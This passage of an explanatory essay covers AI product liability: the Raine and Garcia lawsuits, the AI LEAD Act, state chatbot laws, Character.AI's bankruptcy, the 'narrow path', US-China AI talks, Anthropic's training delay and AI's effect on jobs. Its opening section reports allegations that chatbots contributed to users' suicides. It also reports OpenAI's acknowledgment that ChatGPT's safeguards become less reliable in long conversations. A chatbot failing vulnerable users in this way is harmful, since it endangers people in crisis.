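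This accusation matches Barcay's theory, and OpenAI has to answer it. A court can order a company to hand over internal records, so the lawsuit might reveal what OpenAI rewards its models for, which outsiders have had to take on trust. Sharkey considers this "information-forcing" role one of the best reasons for product liability, because regulators don't yet know enough to write good safety rules. But settlements weaken that role. Garcia's case ended before a trial could make the companies' records public.

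OpenAI first expressed sympathy and acknowledged to CBS News that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. In its formal answer in November 2025, it denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

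Proving the cause will probably be the hardest part of any such case. Research on attachment can suggest that a design makes people more dependent on average, but it can't show what would have happened to one boy without the chatbot. A previous illness doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause, because a product can injure someone who was already vulnerable. Chatbot cases have an advantage over most claims about psychological harm because the company may have kept every message. A jury could then read how the conversation changed and what the chatbot did at each warning sign.

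CHT was a technical advisor to the Raines' lawyers when the lawsuit began, and it helped with publicity. CHT's account, last updated in 2025, lists the case as ongoing, and the Raines' claims remain allegations. In July 2026, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported that hundreds of people had contacted the lawyer Meetali Jain, who directs the Tech Justice Law Project, blaming chatbots for suicides, delusions and dependency.

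The threat of liability seems to affect product design even before a verdict. OpenAI released parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats, its core product. Federal regulators and senators were also pressing both companies by then, so the lawsuits were not the only pressure. Still, Character.AI gave up some of its most engaged users when keeping them had become risky, which is roughly what Barcay's argument implies would happen.

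### The AI LEAD Act and its critics

Lawsuits like these depend on each judge's view of what a product is. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would settle the question for AI systems by classifying them as products in federal law. Under the bill, individuals, groups of users, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill doesn't specify which safety measures developers should take. CHT welcomed the bill in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* as a way to make safety a standard feature of new products.

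Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) judged the AI LEAD Act unlikely to pass as written, and LegisTrack's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it in committee in early 2026. In August 2026, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* described federal AI legislation as slow-moving and lawsuits as one of the main ways to get redress in the near term.

Some critics think Congress should not change liability law. In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Daniel Lyons (2025) argues that special penalties for using AI would discourage people from adopting it and would favor rich companies over start-ups and nonprofits. He would rely on the general laws that already cover harmful conduct. Garcia relied on those laws, so his argument is a stronger objection to new AI statutes than to her lawsuit. The AI LEAD Act falls between general law and entirely new AI rules because it adapts familiar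 product liability rules into a separate version for AI.

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has a more basic objection. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he complains that American liability became the most expansive in the world largely without a vote by any legislature. A vote on the AI LEAD Act would at least answer that complaint. He also argues in Hyperdimensional that software has driven American growth partly because developers have been hard to sue, and that tort liability could halt that growth. In what appear to be his replies to readers, he adds that claims about a product's design are vague and hard for courts to decide.

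The vagueness is a problem for chatbots because nobody knows how warm a companion can be before a jury would call it defective. People harmed by a chatbot may sue, but people it makes less lonely have no reason to, so a cautious company might remove a feature that helps many users. In principle, juries have to weigh those benefits too. Pete Furlong, an analyst at CHT, considers the standard's flexibility an advantage because lawmakers don't have to write detailed rules for products that keep changing. The Institute for Law & AI argues that disagreement about AI's risks makes liability more necessary. Ball is probably right that the first few years would be expensive and unpredictable, but he would need to show that the lost innovation is worth more than the prevented injuries, and his general history of software doesn't show that.

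### State laws and preemption

States have given companies some clearer duties. New York's companion chatbot law, which took effect on November 5, 2025, requires companies to have a protocol for users in crisis and to disclose that the chatbot isn't human, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). California's governor signed a similar law, Senate Bill 243, in October 2025. It took effect in January 2026 and lets injured users sue.

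Congress could preempt such laws, and in May 2025 it was considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. CHT opposed the ban in a May 16 statement that Carlton co-wrote. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. It is unclear whether the ban would have stopped lawsuits like Garcia's. Goldman thought that would depend on the final wording.

Senator Ted Cruz renewed his call for a moratorium in September 2025. In a December executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a preemption bill with an exception for child safety. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so companion chatbot laws bind companies until Congress or a court decides otherwise. Tsalidis (2026) notes in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* that developers also dispute whether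 existing state product liability rules apply to their models at all.

CHT included liability in *The AI Roadmap*, a 2026 report with seven principles for building and governing AI. CHT published it after Barcay had stepped down, so it is better evidence of CHT's direction than of his views. In the CHT podcast episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, Carlton and Furlong called for treating AI as a product, holding companies responsible instead of blaming users, denying AI legal personhood, and requiring independent safety testing before release. That would bring AI closer to how the US handles drugs, which Sharkey takes as her model. Regulators review a drug before it goes on sale, and lawsuits help uncover dangers they missed.

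Carlton dismissed worries about a "patchwork" of state laws, saying companies had weaponized the concept. Yet Project Liberty, in its interview with Barcay, had praised the AI LEAD Act partly for avoiding such a patchwork. The bill would not remove it. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake Andersson, explains that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

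Carlton also said that free speech protection for Character.AI's output would have been the beginning of legal personhood for chatbots. This overstates what happened in Garcia's case, where the company invoked its users' rights and nobody claimed rights for the chatbot. She makes a more convincing practical point, that an injured family might have nobody to sue if courts protected the output and held the company blameless for it.

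### When the company can't pay

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors, but the lawsuits may not have caused its failure. In early December, the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had won its platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running.

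That sum would pay for about three of the injuries in the invented example. Claimants in a bankruptcy usually share what is left after secured lenders are paid, and a buyer can often acquire the business without its old debts. The prospect of bankruptcy also weakens a company's incentive to prevent harm in the first place. If the example company's owners stand to lose at most $15 million, they save money by leaving out the $20 million safety feature, even if every injured user would win in court. Barcay's argument about balance sheets assumes that the company has enough assets to pay for the harm it causes.

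One answer is to sue richer companies that helped. Conway let Garcia proceed against Google as the maker of a component and for allegedly aiding Character.AI. Goldman warns that if model makers are liable for other people's apps, they may stop letting outsiders build on their models, which would leave fewer companies in control of the industry. Under the proposed AI LEAD Act, a company that deploys someone else's AI could ask a court to drop it from a lawsuit only if the developer is available and solvent, according to The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). That wouldn't help much when the same company develops and deploys the AI, as Character.AI did.

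Compulsory insurance might do more. A chatbot company would pay for its risks through yearly premiums, before anyone was hurt, and an insurer could charge less for a safer design. But some possible harms from AI are too large for any insurer to cover. An essay in Noema proposes that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should make its developer pay extra damages for the risk it took.

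## The narrow path between chaos and concentrated power

Liability can make a company pay for the harm its product does, but it doesn't settle who should have powerful AI in the first place. CHT's answer is the "narrow path," which Tristan Harris set out in *The Narrow Path*, a TED talk from April 9, 2025 that CHT also published as an essay. Harris described two directions AI policy could take. In the first, "Let It Rip," developers publish their models, governments deregulate, and any 16-year-old can download the latest system. Harris expected this to end in chaos because scammers, hackers and would-be makers of biological weapons get the same access. In the opposite course, "Lock It Down," governments regulate heavily, and only a few trusted companies or agencies control the strongest systems. He expected this to end in dystopia because he could see no state, company or chief executive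 that people should trust with so much power.

The narrow path avoids both chaos and concentrated power by matching AI's power with responsibility at every level. This is more a goal than a plan, though Harris did list some steps: limits on manipulative companion chatbots for children, product liability, protection for whistleblowers and campaigns against pervasive surveillance. People who disagree about much else could support all of these, but they don't settle the hard cases. If a lab has a model that speeds up vaccine research and also helps with making pathogens, somebody still has to decide whether to publish it, and the principle offers no way to decide.

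### The X-ray glasses

Barcay took up the idea two months later, when he and Aza Raskin interviewed Sam Hammond for *The Narrow Path*, a CHT podcast episode with the same main title as the talk. Hammond is chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and he favors rapid innovation more than most of CHT's guests do. He traced the idea to *The Narrow Corridor*, a book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson about how free societies balance the power of the state against the power of society. Hammond said AI makes this balance harder to maintain because it strengthens both at once. Security agencies can collect more data, while ordinary people gain abilities that once belonged to spies.

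Hammond illustrated the problem with a thought experiment in which everyone wakes up one morning with glasses that can see through walls and clothes. People could get used to living without privacy, or they could shield themselves with copper in their walls and lead in their underwear. The government could also confiscate the glasses and keep them for its own use. Hammond expected a mixture of these responses and ruled out only that nothing would change.

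Barcay turned the example into three ways to fail:

- If everyone has the glasses, people can see which buildings are unlocked and who is away from home.
- If only the state has them, corruption and abuse of power follow.
- If people just adapt, they throw out their social norms and have to invent a new society from scratch.

He wanted a path that avoids all three. But his version omits shielding, or at least folds it into adaptation, even though shielding is the only response that lets people keep their norms. Fixing software flaws before attackers find them is a serious form of shielding. Raskin came closer to shielding later in the episode, when he called for an "Apollo mission" to strengthen society's defenses, which he thought investors would neglect until it was too late. Better defenses help whether AI spreads widely or stays with a few companies, so they may be the most practical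 part of the narrow path.

### Is upheaval a package deal?

Hammond thinks big technologies come as a "package deal." The Industrial Revolution made people far richer, but its dangers and job losses led to regulators and welfare states. Nobody could have the growth without the rest. Barcay worried that this framing leaves out human choice. "I think we can do radically better or radically worse at these transitions," he said.

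Hammond answered that a surfer's skill matters only when there is a wave. He said conservatives may want 10% economic growth from superintelligence without a "post-human" future, but may not be able to get the growth without that future. This is a fair warning against wishful thinking. But when Raskin asked what a failed Industrial Revolution would have looked like, Hammond named nuclear war and a Nazi or Soviet conquest of Europe. If the same technologies could have led there, then they did not determine the outcome, and Barcay was right on the point that matters for policy.

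Hammond's argument about surveillance is harder to answer. He said that "some kind of surveillance state probably is going to be inevitable," and that the useful question is who governs it and within what limits. He argued that weak states fell during the Arab Spring partly because Facebook let their citizens organize. China saw this and took control of its networks, so it is now better prepared for a world full of cheap, powerful AI. Whoever leads in AI will also export it, and Hammond would rather other countries buy surveillance tools with privacy and civil liberties built in than ones from a government that cares about neither. He therefore wants the West to keep its lead in models, chips and energy. He rejects a secret government lab, and he would tighten safety rules for AI developers while clearing out old regulations elsewhere.

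Barcay shared part of this fear. He said democracies may have beaten centralized states in the 20th century because industrial technology happened to suit them, and AI might favor centralized governments instead. Neither he nor Raskin resisted much on surveillance. Raskin called total surveillance "inevitable" with AI, the word Harris had told his TED audience to stop using because it becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy.

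Hammond's argument has a gap, though. A Western company that leads the market doesn't have to design its products to protect civil liberties. It will do so if customers or laws require it, but a race gives governments a reason to be lenient with their own companies. Barcay's argument about incentives applies well here, although he didn't use it in the interview.

Toward the end, Barcay approvingly quoted Hammond's line that building a unified superintelligence is an ideological goal, not a foregone conclusion. Barcay wanted AI that resembles a tool more than a creature, and Hammond agreed this would be safer. Hammond saw little market demand for a "sky god" and attributed the pursuit of one to a messianic streak among a handful of chief executives. Barcay called this "such an important point," but it is awkward for him, because changing what is profitable may not stop the most dangerous project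 in AI if belief drives it.

### The race with China

The usual objection to proposals like these is that a country or company that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. CHT examined the international version of this claim in *America and China Are Racing to Different AI Futures*, an episode released on December 18, 2025. Harris hosted it without Barcay, and its main claims come from his guests, the technology analyst Selina Xu and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

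Xu said that China's national AI strategy, "AI Plus," doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The strategy is for officials to put AI into factories, hospitals and government. Sheehan added that US export controls limit how many advanced chips China has, and a chip running a hospital's software can't be used for a giant training project. He argued that a government secretly betting everything on superintelligence probably wouldn't tell local officials across the country to use up its chips. As evidence against his view, he notes in the CHT transcript that DeepSeek's founder does believe in general intelligence and that nobody can rule out a hidden data center.

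Their account makes the race look less like a contest for a single goal, and Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, also finds that the race framework oversimplifies the two countries' goals. Some Americans who promoted the framework had money at stake. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the heads of Palantir and Scale AI urged Washington to beat China while their companies were winning defense contracts, worth up to $10 billion in Palantir's case. Their financial interest is a good reason to check their claims, though it doesn't make them wrong. The danger remains even if the two countries' goals differ, because they can compete for military advantage without agreeing on what they are building.

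In 2026 the two governments started to negotiate. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in May that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to hold official talks on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that after their September summit in Washington they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but it saw no major breakthroughs. They met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary said they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side has explained how this will work.

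So rivalry doesn't rule out agreement. But these promises require little, because neither country has to build less powerful systems or let the other inspect anything. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US tightened China's access to chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. This looks a lot like what Sheehan predicted. He thought a binding treaty was unrealistic for now and expected "safety in parallel," in which each country regulates AI for its own reasons and they share what they learn.

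### Can one company slow down?

The claim about competition is easier to test on companies. In the September call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading lab, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then try to bring in authoritarian states.

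Anthropic then made a larger sacrifice. It delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). According to the announcement, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If nobody else slows down, a six-week delay uses up between 12% and 23% of that lead.

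A company in a close race can therefore choose to slow down, at least a little. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it," which is close to what Barcay told Hammond. But Anthropic is an unusually easy case because it was ahead of its rivals and had just listed on the stock market. A company in fourth place might not survive the same decision. Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable."

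Six weeks may also be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead is far shorter than that, so the group wants an immediate pause in AI research and then an international deal. If the group is right, competition lets a company slow down briefly but not for long enough to solve the problem, which supports the case for changing everyone's incentives at once.

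The narrow path's original problem is who would make the changes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but he doesn't trust the industry to regulate itself, least of all under the company that is winning. If a few leading labs set the pace together, they come close to what Harris called "Lock It Down." Outside evaluators with real access fit the narrow path better because they check a lab's power without giving it to someone else.

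### Work

Barcay's fullest discussion of jobs is CHT's *AI and the Future of Work* (2025), an episode he hosted on December 4. Molly Kinder, then at the Brookings Institution, had worked with Yale's Budget Lab to study whether AI had disrupted American employment in the nearly three years since ChatGPT's release. They found that the mix of jobs mostly wasn't moving away from the occupations AI could affect most, and that it was changing about as fast as it had at the same stage of the computer and the internet.

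Kinder said this method would detect a house on fire but not a fire on one stove. If 20 of every 1,000 workers are in customer service and AI pushes four of them into other occupations, a fifth of customer service workers have lost their jobs, but the national mix of occupations has shifted by only 0.4 percentage points. The data showed more churn among the youngest workers, and a Stanford study called "Canaries in the Coal Mine" found sizable effects on young people in exposed occupations. Kinder thought AI was contributing, but she couldn't separate its effect from those of interest rates, tariffs and the overhiring of programmers during the pandemic.

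Barcay doubted that the calm would last. In the *Your Undivided Attention* conversation, he argued that change would come in jumps rather than rise steadily from 10% to 20% to 30%. His reasoning works if a job is a bundle of tasks. When AI can do nine tasks out of ten, the employer still needs a person for the tenth, so employment looks stable. Once AI learns the tenth, the whole job can disappear. He used radiologists as his example.

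Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, agreed that change would come "slowly and then all at once" if AI agents work as the labs hope. Kinder expected a slower process, even for radiologists, because so much work depends on relationships and messy institutions. Both expect employment to be stable at first, so stable figures don't show which of them is right. Barcay's prediction is hard to refute for the same reason, and he gave no date for it. The finding is also a year old, and Amodei says progress has become drastically faster since the summer of 2026, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a forecast.

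Barcay also asked whether companies were "pulling up the job ladder" by cutting entry-level positions. This may be his best example of bad incentives outside chatbots. Training a beginner costs money now, and the trained worker can leave for a competitor. If AI does the beginner's work, each company saves money by hiring only experienced people, and within a few years there aren't enough experienced people to hire. Kinder saw the same short-term pressure from investors. She cited a Morgan Stanley projection that more than half of the return on AI would come from labor savings. She also noted that unions are weakest in the most exposed industries, such as finance, where they represent about 1% of workers.

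Mollick was more hopeful because every company can buy the same few models, so replacing staff with them gives no lasting advantage over competitors. That is probably true in the long run, but a company under pressure this quarter may cut jobs anyway. Kinder was working on incentives for employers to keep hiring and training beginners. Newton reported in *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI* that she has since decided to leave Brookings and start an organization devoted to the AI transition.
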